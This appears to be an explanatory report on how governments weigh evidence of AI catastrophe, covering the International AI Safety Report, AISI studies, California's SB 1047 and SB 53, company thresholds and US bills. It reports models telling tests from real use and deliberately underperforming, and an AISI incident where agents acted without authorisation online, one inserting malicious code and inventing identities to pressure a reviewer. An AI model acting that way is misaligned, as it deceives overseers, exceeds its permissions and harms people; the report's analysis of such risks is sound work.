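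Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review involving more than 100 experts, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. In one study it cites, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models' error rates then rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

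A good test result may not carry over to other models or tasks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, checked whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed case, but AISI later saw serious misconduct from a newer model in a different test.

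AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

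Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, so about one in five of that model's 43 runs went wrong. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable by permitted means. Some agents also reused accounts that others had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

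AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. On 23 October AISI published a follow-up study of why Mythos 5 had tried to attack the software project. This single incident does not give a reliable rate of misconduct, but it is enough to show that such misconduct can happen.

Smaller AI incidents harm people. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms his bill covered, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked attackers use AI in cyberattacks. What these incidents imply about catastrophes depends on how much rarer larger incidents are. Suppose 1,000 incidents a year each cost at least $1 million. If incidents ten times as costly are a tenth as common, we should expect one incident a year costing at least $1 billion, but if they are a hundredth as common, we should expect one every thousand years. Counting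 incidents costing at least $10 million would show which pattern holds at that size, but the pattern might change at sizes nobody has seen. An AI system escaping human control might also have little in common with a large scam, so these counts might not help predict it.

A causal model divides a catastrophe into steps and assigns a probability to each. If an attack needs five steps and each has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the attack has a 3 per cent chance of success. That chance rises to 17 per cent if each step has a 70 per cent chance, and falls to 0.2 per cent if each has a 30 per cent chance. Modest disagreements about each step therefore produce very different totals, and the model leaves out any route that nobody has thought of. It is more useful for finding a step that a safeguard could block than for estimating the overall probability.

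Experts can draw on all of this evidence in their forecasts, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check those forecasts against. Forecasters can build a track record on shorter-term questions, such as which tests AI models will pass next year. A forecaster who does well on those questions probably understands how fast AI is improving, but may still be wrong about how often the improvements will end in disaster.

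### The evidence dilemma

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues use "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face when AI changes faster than evidence about its risks appears. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report does not recommend a policy.

Regulators have always had to act on incomplete evidence. Tetraethyl lead was the same chemical in 1965 as in 1925, but a developer may replace an AI model before researchers have studied how people use it. The 2026 report, which covers evidence published before December 2025, concluded that AI systems could not yet escape human control in a lasting way, though they were improving in relevant skills. AISI's incident happened five months after the report came out. It did not refute that conclusion, since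 AISI stopped the agents within about an hour of the alarm, but a government relying on the report would not have known about the incident.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, is also harder to undo than passing a rule that doesn't work, because a developer cannot recall the weights, whereas a legislature can repeal the rule, though it may be slow to do so.

### Can a prediction be evidence?

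Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes "theoretical prediction and scientific reasoning" as well as observed harm. Their example is a nuclear weapon, which we can reliably predict would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. They also count historical comparisons, simulations and attempts to make a system fail.

The nuclear example shows that a prediction can be good evidence, but it is an unusually favourable case. Before anyone built a bomb, physicists had measured how uranium atoms split and how much energy this releases. AI researchers have no comparable theory. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviours.

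Critics reply that if untested forecasts count as evidence, they could justify almost any restriction, since people can always imagine a large enough disaster. People can also imagine disasters that restrictions would cause. Lofgren and Eshoo, for example, warned that SB 1047 could harm American innovation when the United States' lead over China in AI was "by no means guaranteed".

This is a good reason to be wary of forecasts, but the bill's opponents relied on them too. Lofgren predicted that companies might leave California or withhold models there, citing Meta's decision to withhold some models from Europe because of European rules. That was a reasonable forecast based on one precedent under different laws. But a legislature that accepts a forecast about business losses can't dismiss one about deaths just because it is a forecast.

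A forecast deserves more weight if it predicts something we can check sooner. AISI says that the kind of deception it saw in July had until recently been "largely theoretical", and Bengio says much the same of several other concerns in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Suppose one theory gave an 80 per cent chance that such deception would have appeared by now, and a rival theory gave 20 per cent. Seeing the deception multiplies the odds on the first theory by four, so someone who had thought that theory 1 per cent likely should now think it about 4 per cent likely. Failed predictions must lower the odds in the same way. The later steps towards a catastrophe remain untested.

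### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues set out 15 goals for rules that require developers to collect and share evidence. They find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do more to meet them. Such rules usually cost much less than a ban, so weaker evidence of danger is enough to justify them. But they prevent a dangerous release only if someone acts on the evidence.

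California chose this approach in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but the law does not specify how good the plan must be. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report dangers.

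The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that amendments removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Another amendment partly restored the demand for observed harm. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. In the July version, the theft of a model's weights counted whether or not anyone was hurt. Under the final version, theft and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Deception can count without an injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer to get round controls, and does so in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that saw an agent behave as Mythos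 5 did towards the software project would probably not have to report it. California may therefore not learn about near misses that could warn it of something worse.

### Thresholds set in advance

A company or government can decide in advance which evidence will lead to which response, so that nobody can raise the standard once the evidence arrives. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that many of these frameworks contain such commitments. The frameworks cover different risks and commit companies to different responses, and outsiders have no established way to check a company's decision that a risk is acceptable.

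The threshold also has to leave time to respond. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 100 on a test, scores rise by 10 a month, and safeguards take four months to build. A company that waits for a score of 100 will be four months late, so it should start work at 60. Google uses early warning thresholds for this purpose. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that a revised version of the model might reach the critical level within months.

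Anthropic has a threshold that applies if AI is speeding up progress enough, or if the company expects it to. In an amended filing for its share offering on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It thus accepted a prediction as enough to trigger its own rule, a much lower standard of evidence than observed casualties.

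However, Anthropic wrote the threshold itself, and outsiders cannot fully check its expectations. A company selling shares has a legal reason not to mislead investors, but it also has a reason to mention every possible risk, so that investors cannot later accuse it of hiding one. The statement is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic is willing to treat as a trigger than of how likely a catastrophe is.

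### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026 members of Congress released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says it included a voluntary testing programme and would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its central part as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size.

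Progress then slowed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that members could not agree and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Eleven AI bills had passed committee over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

By 4 December Congress had three major proposals before it, including a revised FRONTIER Act, but had passed none. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

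| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | Evidence it would produce | Limits on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Risk assessments and outside audits | No release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe |
| SB 53 (California) | Law | Published safety plans and incident reports | Developers must follow their own plans |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations, audits and incident reports | The government could block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding safety standards |
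| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Evaluations | Advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Findings of government evaluators inside companies | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on developers, much as American law does for new medicines. Its effect would depend on the standard of proof. If a developer had to show a 99.9 per cent chance that a model was safe, supporting that claim with a clean record would take about 3,000 earlier releases, so the regulator would have to accept tests and causal models instead. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the government slow development, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. A company that released a model every two months would release nine in that time.
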